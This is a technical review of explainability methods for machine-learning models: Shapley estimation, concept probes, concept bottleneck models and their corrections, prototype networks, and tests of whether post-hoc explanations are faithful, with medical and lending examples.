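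A common way to improve the sampling is to draw subsets in pairs, each containing exactly the features that the other lacks. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that this works because only the difference between the two predictions in a pair affects the result. In the loan example, debt's 0.225 is half the sum of the two pair differences, 0.60 − 0.20 and 0.35 − 0.30. Their estimator had the best average rank among eleven estimators across eight tasks. On the largest task, which had 101 features, each estimator used 11,126 evaluations instead of the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ needed to cover every subset. Faster exact algorithms exist for some models, including those built from decision trees.

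Sampling error is therefore becoming less of a problem. It is harder to decide how to treat a feature as unknown, because most models can't run with a missing value for income. One method substitutes values from other people even if the combination is unrealistic, so the model may have to score an applicant with a low income and a very large mortgage. Another averages over people who resemble the applicant in the features already known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

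Both approaches have drawbacks. Suppose a credit model uses income but not postcode, and people in some postcodes earn less. Learning an applicant's postcode changes the prediction we would expect, so the second approach can give the postcode an attribution although the model never used it. The first approach correctly gives it zero, but relies on the model's behaviour for improbable applicants. The first seems better for explaining what the model computes. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the second as standard. Lundberg and Lee also define SHAP using the second approach, but then assume that features are independent to simplify the calculation, which makes it equivalent to the first.

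The developer also has to choose whose values replace the missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so switching from zero to the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that using a different set of reference people changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so more computing power won't make the answers converge. Attributions also depend on the format of the data. In an example from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), an age of 30 appears very important when the data contain exact ages but can appear much less important when ages are grouped into ranges.

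Approved applicants are a natural reference for explaining a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses them to explain credit models built from decision trees. It sorts the features into six groups, so each comparison can be computed exactly with 2⁶ = 64 evaluations. But the Shapley formula doesn't specify which approved applicants to use. The groups are also too broad for a refusal letter, since a high attribution for "revolving credit" could reflect a large balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

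### Post-hoc concept methods

All these methods assign credit to pixels or columns of data. Researchers who want to look for a concept such as "bone spur" start with a *linear probe*, which Koh and colleagues used to recover their ten findings from an ordinary network. They collect X-rays with and without spurs, run them through the trained network and record the intermediate numbers *a* at one layer. They then fit a linear formula, w·a + b, that separates the two groups. The formula gives each new X-ray a spur score, and the quality of the score depends on the examples and the layer.

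An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, a layer might output two numbers, a₁ and a₂, where a₂ tracks bone spurs perfectly and the network computes the grade as 3a₁. A probe would detect the spurs without error, even though a₂ has no effect on the grade. Training can leave such unused information in a layer because a pattern that helps detect one thing often carries information about another.

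Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed *TCAV* to measure the effect. It begins like a probe. The analyst supplies examples of a concept and a set of random images, and fits a linear classifier to their intermediate numbers. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. For each image in a class, the method then computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the class score h changes as the intermediate numbers move in the direction of v:

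S = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which S is positive. In the example above, S would be zero because the grade does not depend on a₂.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images as the contrast each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs significantly from 0.5. When they examined what made a network recognise zebras, this test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" and left "striped" as the most important concept.

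TCAV gives one score for a concept across a whole class of images, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to explaining one patient's grade. The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that slightly raises the output for every image gets the maximum score of 1. The example images used to build a concept vector can change what it represents. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs wore suits. A "bone spur" vector built from elderly patients' X-rays might similarly capture other signs of age.

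Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more advanced disease had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV provides no way to do this.

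Part of the reason is that the network does not use the concept score to compute its grade, so changing the score does not change the grade. A developer could instead shift the network's intermediate numbers along v, but related concepts tend to have overlapping vectors, so a shift towards "no bone spur" may also change how the network represents the joint space. The shift may also produce a combination of numbers that no real X-ray would, and nobody knows how the network should behave in that case.

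*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, puts concepts on a map and needs no examples from the user. A language model lists visual features of each class, such as a hornbill's yellow beak, and a second AI model finds and outlines them in photographs. The software discards features that are found too rarely or cover too little of the object. To get the vector for each remaining concept, it averages the network's intermediate values over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average over 100 examples of other concepts.

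To explain a new image, ConEx multiplies the feature maps by the components of that vector, adds them and keeps the positive part. This is the Grad-CAM recipe with a concept vector in place of the averaged gradients, and it produces a map of where the concept appears. The software multiplies this map by an ordinary attribution map, so that only regions which both contain the concept and contribute to the class stay bright. Last, it blanks out the concept's region and measures the relative fall in the predicted probability p:

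wₖ = (p − p without concept k) / p

If p drops from 0.80 to 0.60, the concept gets a weight of 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concept maps. A user can therefore see how much the yellow beak mattered and where it is.

Blanking out a region gives better evidence than a probe that a model uses a concept, but it removes everything in the region, not only the named concept. Covering a bone spur in a knee image, for example, could also hide part of the joint space. In a study, 58 people matched concepts highlighted by ConEx to the right description 72% of the time, against 58% and 34% for two older methods, so the concepts are at least recognisable. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on everyday objects, birds and dogs, not on medical images.

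The ConEx paper presents the method as good at leaving out spurious cues. This is a doubtful virtue in an explanation, because users need to know if a network relies on something in the background. ConEx draws its concepts from descriptions of the object and filters them by how well they cover it, so it would be unlikely to include a hospital's marker on an X-ray, even if the network relied on that marker.

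### Written reasons from a language model

A language model can also state its reasons in words. If a doctor asks why it suspects sepsis, it will write a fluent paragraph, perhaps about a rising heart rate. It produces this paragraph as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words from the conversation so far, and no step in that process inspects the calculation that produced the earlier answer. Reasons written before the answer are more likely to affect it, because they become part of the input from which the model computes it, but the rest of the input can still affect the answer without appearing in the reasons. In both cases, the reasons can change with the phrasing of the question and with the randomness that most systems use to pick words. If the doctor objects that the heart rate came from a loose sensor, the model may revise its answer. But it might have done so after any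 confident objection, so the revision is weak evidence that the heart rate influenced the first answer.

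## How models are built to reason through human concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output only from the scores of its stated findings, so the output depends on those findings. A language model's written reasons can differ from the calculation behind its answer, because nothing forces the answer to depend on them.

### The two parts of the model

The *concept encoder*, g, takes an input x, such as a knee X-ray, and produces k numbers, one for each concept. The *label predictor*, f, takes those k numbers and produces the output, such as an arthritis grade. The whole model is

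ŷ = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues describe a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. The developer resizes one layer to hold exactly k numbers, one for each concept, and adds a penalty during training whenever a number differs from the recorded value of its concept. The model uses the recorded findings only during training and afterwards works from the X-ray alone. Researchers built models of this kind in 2009, before the name existed, to recognise faces and identify animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy.

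How much of the model's reasoning a radiologist can read depends on f. Knab and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found that most developers use a linear formula for f, which gives each concept a visible weight. Koh and colleagues used one for their second task, identifying birds. For the knee X-rays they used a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could read the ten findings but would have to change them and watch the grade to learn how the network combined them.

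### Three ways to train it

L_C is the error in a concept score, L_Y is the error in the grade, and c and y are the recorded concepts and grade. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes, with sums over the training cases.

- **Independent training** fits the two parts separately. The encoder minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and the label predictor minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The predictor learns from the recorded concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's imperfect scores.
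- **Sequential training** fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the predictor to the encoder's scores by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). If the encoder detects sclerosis poorly, the predictor can give sclerosis less weight.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)], where j runs over the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much concept error counts relative to grade error in training. Suppose a change to the encoder would cut the grade error by 0.10 but raise the concept error by 0.20. With λ = 1, the weighted total rises by 0.10, so training avoids the change. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.098, so training makes the change, and the "bone spur" score moves a little further from what radiologists mean by a bone spur. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches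 the sequential version. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

Knab and colleagues found no scheme that was best in every respect. Joint training lets the two parts adapt to each other, but it can also cause *leakage*, where a score carries information beyond its concept's meaning. Independent training usually limits leakage and makes corrections more effective. However, its label predictor can learn only from cases with recorded concepts, whereas a sequential predictor can also use X-rays that have only a grade.

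### Correcting a score

Take a model with three concepts, a linear label predictor and invented figures:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Score × weight | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Severity score** | | | **2.34** | **1.38** |

The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an image artefact and sets its score to 0, which lowers the severity score from 2.34 to 1.38. Changing a concept's score in this way is called an *intervention*. She could also intervene to compare how much each concept affects the severity score. Setting narrowing to 0 instead would give 0.99, so this severity score depends more on the narrowing than on the spur.

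The intervention changes a number in the model, not the patient's knee, so 1.38 is not a forecast of how severe the arthritis would be if a surgeon removed a bone spur. The weight of 1.2 reflects how often spurs and high grades occurred together in the training data, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

Entering a correction is harder than it looks in the table. Knab and colleagues point out that in many models a zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or no information. If an X-ray cuts off the edge of the joint, the radiologist cannot tell whether there is a spur, but she has no separate way to enter "unknown". Other models use scores with no fixed range, so "absent" has no obvious number. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) follow the common convention of replacing "absent" with the 5th percentile of the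 probabilities that the model gave that concept on the training data, and "present" with the 95th. The effect of a correction then depends partly on the choice of percentiles, which the radiologist never sees.

### Concepts without hand-labelled images

Few datasets come with a radiologist's findings for every image, but hospitals often have this information in the radiologists' written reports. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, used such reports to build a bottleneck model for chest X-rays. A consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the relevant concepts for five diseases and for healthy lungs. Software then searched the reports for matching phrases, skipping negated ones, and recorded which of 17 concepts each report mentioned.

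This takes little effort and keeps the radiologist's vocabulary. However, the software marks a concept as absent if the report's writer simply didn't mention it. Some concepts also nearly restate the diagnosis. "Infection", for example, is one of the four concepts for pneumonia, and a doctor learns little from knowing that the model diagnosed pneumonia because it detected an infection.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that someone has already trained. For each concept they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, and find a concept vector v in the same way as TCAV. The score for a new image is

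a · v / |v|²

where a stands for the network's intermediate numbers. A new linear predictor, with most of its weights at or near zero, then computes the output from these scores. Despite the name, this is not a post-hoc explanation of the original network, since the new predictor replaces the network's last step.

The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the training images with concepts. On a bird dataset, an ordinary bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to perform similarly. There can still be too few concepts, however. With eight skin concepts, the model separated malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network on one dataset, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset, it scored 0.736 against 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their model matches the original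 on both datasets, but the scores on the second don't support this.

Their design also lets developers edit the whole model. A developer who finds that a concept counts towards the wrong diagnosis can reduce its weight for every future patient, whereas an intervention corrects only one patient's score.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also do without example images. They ask GPT-3, an early large language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things often found around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Software removes phrases that are too long, too similar to each other or too close to the name of a class. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, then scores how well each phrase fits each image, and training aligns the bottleneck with those scores. The method takes hours and works for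 very large tasks. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it produced 4,505 concepts, though the final formula used only 25 to 35 per category.

The developer gives up expert control over what the concepts mean. A score called "bone spur" would reflect whatever CLIP associates with those words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. A language model may also suggest concepts that no image could show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the suggestions for pictures of skin lesions included "warm to the touch".

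De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, reverse the order. They first find patterns that a trained network already detects, and only then give them names:

1. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the first network's intermediate numbers as a new, usually longer list and then reconstructs the originals from it. A penalty keeps most of the list at zero for any one image, which encourages each entry to respond to a single recognisable pattern.
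2. For each entry, they show the AI model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. They train a new concept layer on these labels, followed by a linear label predictor that relies on few concepts.

The name is only a guess about what the entry responds to, so the third step trains on the labels to tie the score to the name instead of the original pattern. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, so the 73 skin-lesion concepts would have cost under $12 and the 2,648 ImageNet concepts about $424.

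In one test, the model mistook another kind of skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the correct diagnosis. Some of the concepts for ordinary moles had less sensible names that referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting that the researchers added to the images misled GPT-4.1. A dermatologist would have to check the list of concepts before anyone relied on it, which would add back some of the human work that the method saves.

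*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that uses CLIP's intermediate representations. A language model rates the candidate concepts, and the software discards those with low ratings, including concepts that describe the background. In ConEx, such filtering could hide a cue that the network still used. In a bottleneck model, removing a concept prevents the label predictor from using it, except for any information about it that leaks through the other concepts' scores.

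### Recovering the accuracy that a short list loses

Wherever the concepts come from, the list may omit information needed for the prediction. Marcou and colleagues show how far accuracy can fall as a result, using photographs of 50 kinds of animal. A strict bottleneck model, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept, was 92.3% accurate with all 85 available concepts but only 68.2% accurate with nine. A standard network, which does not use the concepts, stayed at about 92.5%.

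One remedy is to let each concept carry more than a single number. *Concept embeddings*, which *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced, give each concept two lists of numbers, v⁺ for when it is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. The encoder also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

A radiologist who rules out a bone spur sets p to 0, which leaves only v⁻. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, a model of this kind using the same nine animal concepts reached 91.9%, close to the standard network's score.

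The encoder computes both lists separately for each image, so the list for "bone spur present" can differ between patients. A radiologist can still read p, but p no longer represents everything the label predictor receives for that concept. Her correction also switches between two lists she cannot read, one of which may contain information about something other than spurs.

The other remedy is a *side channel*, a path from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a version of their model with one, whose output is

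concept part + r(a)

where r is a second linear formula applied directly to the network's intermediate numbers. They fit the concept part first and then freeze it, so r only has to make up for what the concepts miss. On the second skin-lesion dataset, this raised the score from 0.736 to 0.801. Because the two parts simply add up, a developer can switch off the side channel and see what the concepts alone would have predicted.

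A side channel reduces a user's control more than an embedding does, because correcting a concept may not change what the side channel contributes. Suppose a lender's model uses the concepts "high debt for income" and "recent missed payment" along with a side channel. A loan officer notices that the model has counted a repaid loan and corrects the debt score. If the side channel also responds to the repaid loan, its contribution stays the same, and the model may still recommend refusal for a reason the officer has just shown to be wrong.

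Marcou and colleagues found this effect in a test with 22 bird concepts. With a side channel of 20 numbers, accuracy improved as they corrected more concepts. With 500 numbers and no special training, accuracy barely changed however many concepts they corrected. They solved the problem by adding a term to the training loss:

L_int = L_Y(output after setting every concept to its true value, y)

This term penalises the model for wrong answers that remain after a full correction, so the model cannot learn to rely entirely on the side channel. With it, the model responded to corrections about equally well at both sizes, but the side channel remained unreadable.

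### Passing a correction on to related concepts

In the worked example, setting the bone spur score to 0 left the narrowing score at 0.9. But spurs and narrowing tend to occur together, and whatever caused the encoder's error on spurs may also have caused one on narrowing. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the radiologist would have to check and correct each score herself.

*Stochastic concept bottleneck models* treat the scores as uncertain quantities that vary together. For each image, the encoder estimates a mean for every score and a covariance for every pair, which measures how closely the two move together. When a user fixes one score, a standard formula for normal distributions updates the others. For two concepts it is

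new mean₂ = mean₂ + (covariance / variance₁) × (corrected value₁ − mean₁)

These models work with raw scores, which a fixed curve converts to probabilities. In this example, the raw scores are 1.4 for the spur and 2.2 for narrowing, which correspond to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Each score has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If the radiologist marks the spur as absent and the software enters this as −2.0, the narrowing score becomes 2.2 + 0.5 × (−2.0 − 1.4) = 0.5. The probability of narrowing falls from 0.90 to 0.62, even though the radiologist changed only the spur.

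This saves effort when the encoder's mistakes are linked, but does harm when they aren't. If the joint space is plainly narrow and only the spur was an artefact, the radiologist's correct intervention on the spur makes a good joint-space score worse. Marcou and colleagues saw a mild form of this with the animal photographs, where the first few corrections slightly reduced the average quality of the concept scores before further corrections improved it. A sensible interface would show the radiologist which other scores had changed and let her restore them.

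The number of covariances also grows quickly with the number of concepts. For 112 bird concepts there are 6,216 pairs, and a user cannot check them all. Marcou and colleagues extend the same mechanism to a side channel, so that correcting a concept also shifts the unnamed numbers that vary with it. In the lending example, correcting the debt score could also reduce the side channel's contribution, but only if the model had learned that the two were related.

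### Making an ordinary network accept corrections

A hospital may already have an accurate network that it doesn't want to replace. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) shows how to correct such a network without building a bottleneck. The method requires a set of images labelled with concepts, but this set can be smaller than the training set.

They first train a probe q that predicts the concepts from the network's intermediate numbers z. When a doctor enters corrected concepts c′, the software searches for new numbers z′ that minimise

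w × L_C(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

The first term pushes the probe's prediction toward agreement with the doctor, the second keeps z′ close to the original, and w sets the balance between them. The rest of the network then computes a new output from z′.

This method shares a weakness with all probes, which can find a concept that the network does not use. In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, a₂ tracks bone spurs perfectly, but the network computes the grade as 3a₁. The smallest edit that removes the spur changes only a₂, so the grade stays the same. Marcinkevičs and colleagues therefore also retrain the network so that its output after an edit is closer to the right answer. In the simplest version, they retrain only the part after the edited layer, and the network in this example would start using a₂.

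On chest X-rays, they report that retrained networks could respond to corrections as well as bottleneck models and be more accurate. However, the task favoured the method. The networks had to predict whether a scan showed any finding at all, and the concepts were the individual findings, so a doctor who entered the correct concepts had practically entered the answer. The method also explains less than a bottleneck does. The network doesn't calculate its output from the probe's scores, so a doctor can't work out the output from them.

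### Prototype networks

Some networks have an interpretable design but no named concepts. A *prototype network* compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, and its explanations take the form "this looks like that". In ProtoPNet, the best-known version, the developer chooses how many prototypes each class has (ten in the original version). Each prototype is a list of numbers that comes to represent a patch of a training image. For a new X-ray, the network measures how similar each region is to each prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those similarities. A radiologist would see a patch of her patient's knee next to a similar patch from an earlier patient with severe arthritis, and how much the similarity added to the score.

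Nobody has to label or name concepts, and the comparisons are part of the model's calculation. But the radiologist has to guess what the resemblance is, much as she does with a heatmap, and she has no bone spur score to correct.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, caution that comparing inputs with prototypes doesn't by itself make a network more interpretable than a linear classifier. Of the 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging that they examined in detail, only 26 offered explanations based on image parts or earlier cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Many of the others used prototypes for different purposes, such as coping with scarce labels, and some discarded them after training. For the two most common tasks (49 of the 101 papers), Le and colleagues kept only papers with new designs, so the proportions may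 differ in routine applications.

### Accuracy against an unrestricted network

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results on how much accuracy models lose by using concepts. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except for the chest X-rays, where Rafferty and colleagues report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

| Source | Task | Unrestricted network | Concept model |
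|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | 200 bird species | 76.7 | 73.7 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Seven types of skin lesion | 79.4 | 72.8 |
| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | 76.2 | 72.2 |
| Marcou and colleagues, with side channel | 200 bird species, 112 concepts | 68.6 | 71.8 |
| Marcou and colleagues, with side channel | 200 bird species, 22 concepts | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Marcou and colleagues, with side channel | 50 animals, 85 concepts | 92.9 | 92.8 |
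| Marcou and colleagues, with side channel | 50 animals, 9 concepts | 92.5 | 91.8 |
| Rafferty and colleagues | Five chest diseases or healthy | 0.740 | 0.866 |

The comparison by De Santis and colleagues is the most demanding, because they also required short explanations. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction, but the paper required that five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. Accuracy on skin lesions rose to 75.5% when averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, but longer explanations also leave more room for leakage. The largest loss was on the one medical task. De Santis told MIT that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours".

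Marcou and colleagues report a concept model that outperforms an unrestricted network at identifying birds. But their unrestricted network was weak, scoring 68.6%, compared with 76.7% for the one De Santis and colleagues used on the same bird collection. The bird task also suits concept models unusually well because every bird of a species has the same recorded concepts. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear formula given all 112 recorded concepts identified the species every time. A knee model lacks this advantage because two patients with the same arthritis grade can have different findings.

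The loss of accuracy also depends on how much a task differs from the model's training. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed label predictor with a second bottleneck that computes concept scores from text. The model then picks the class whose scores best match the image's, so a user can add a class by typing its name. On average, its accuracy was 3.94% below CLIP's after training on the target dataset and 9.84% below without that training.

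Rafferty and colleagues report the only medical result in the table that favours concepts. The large apparent advantage came from one choice of label predictor, a decision tree. With the same concepts, a small neural network had an F1 of 0.688, below the unrestricted network's 0.740. The 0.740 is also puzzling, because it is higher than both the precision (0.555) and the recall (0.731) reported for that network. F1 combines these two quantities and can't exceed both if Rafferty and colleagues averaged all three over the diseases in the same way. Until someone explains or repeats the comparison, it is weak evidence that a bottleneck improves diagnosis.

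## Tests of whether post-hoc explanations match the model

A hospital or lender that keeps an unrestricted network has to explain it after the fact, so it needs to know whether the explanation describes that network. Researchers can check this without human participants by altering the network or its input and seeing whether the explanation changes as it should. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2022. In 2025 and 2026, researchers added a proof about feature rankings and extended the tests to language models.

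### Scrambling the network

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that looks the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers cannot be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising the weights of trained image networks one layer after another, starting at the output, and comparing each new heatmap with the original. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

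Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and heart regardless of what the network had learned.

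Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled much of the network, but the signs of the attributions lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes in the image remain visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. A doctor who sees the map in a single colour, without the signs, could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for the original network's.

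Later work questioned how much the test shows about a method in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps highlighted the correct object for each network and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gave the original test more support, finding that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambling.

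Guided backpropagation also passed a test in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which scrambled the weights of networks that read chest X-rays. A method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Of the eight methods tested, five failed on a network that detects collapsed lungs and two failed on a network that detects pneumonia. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published list of approved methods and would have to run the test on its own network, which takes little computation. Failing is more informative than passing, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

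### Hiding a biased rule

A lender facing an audit may want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that this is possible. They built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or sex, and hid that rule from both explanation methods.

LIME and SHAP run altered cases through a model, and many of these look like no real person because the software changes features without regard to how they go together. Slack and colleagues exploited this with a model that applied a biased rule to realistic cases and a harmless rule to unrealistic ones. The explanations then mostly described the harmless rule. The first two columns of figures below show how often the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first when the harmless rule used a single feature. The last column shows how often the model built to deceive SHAP still made the same decision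 as the biased rule.

| Data | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, decided by race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities, decided by racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants, decided by sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Hiding the biased rule was somewhat harder with SHAP than with LIME. On the crime data, models built to hide the rule from SHAP had to forgo a quarter of the biased decisions, while those built to hide it from LIME kept them all. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, SHAP no longer ranked race as the most important feature in only 67% of the COMPAS cases.

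Slack and colleagues chose an extreme rule, which an auditor could have caught without any explanation method by comparing the decisions for real defendants of different races. Comparing decisions is a better way to look for discrimination than reading a list of attributions. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking ranking from LIME or SHAP does not prove that a model is unbiased, but not that ordinary lenders' models behave this way by accident. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method intended to withstand the attack.

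### Methods that disagree

Two methods can also contradict each other without any attempt to deceive. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between methods. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

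Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to several models and measured how well the results matched. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan data, which had twenty features. For news text, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words.

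On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the features they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. In the earlier example of the applicant with two missed payments, the gradient was zero while integrated gradients attributed the whole score to the missed payments, and both calculations were correct. The pairs that agreed most on the tabular data were closely related methods, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

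A user with two conflicting rankings has no accepted way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues asked people who work with these methods how they would choose, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree more often. Users would then face this choice less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

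### What attributions cannot establish

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. They are also *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these seemingly desirable properties prevent the attributions from reliably answering some of the questions people most want to ask.

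A feature attribution can fail to show whether an applicant would benefit from having more savings. Suppose a credit score depends only on savings, and is 0.2 at a baseline of no savings and 0.5 for an applicant with $10,000. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so the attribution to savings must be 0.3. It is 0.3 whether the score is still rising at $10,000, in which case more savings would help her, or peaked at $8,000 and is now falling, in which case more would hurt. For methods that also satisfy linearity, the same argument applies to models with many features.

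The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes she is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near her value with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Now consider any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Call its worst-case success rate for models of the first kind its specificity, and for models of the second kind its sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

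specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin does just as well, since it gives 0.5 for each. The same result applies to whether a network responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

This worst-case result proves that the rule fails for some models, but not that it fails for a particular lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether explanations could be used to identify which direction of change would raise the output and which features mattered locally. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because these networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers asked about single pixels, which no radiologist would do,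 so the tabular results are more worrying.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The paper understates the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues when it describes it as a result about highly complex models, since their counterexamples are simple too.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also deals with correlated features, and proves that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different meaning here, that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose total debt and monthly repayments rise and fall together, and a lender could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on debt and the other on repayments. A ranking that stays the same when the lender switches models must either be wrong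 about one of them or leave the two features tied. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They favour a method that draws on an ensemble of models. This suits a regulator who wants to know which features matter in lending generally, but is less useful to a refused applicant who wants to know about the one model used in their case.

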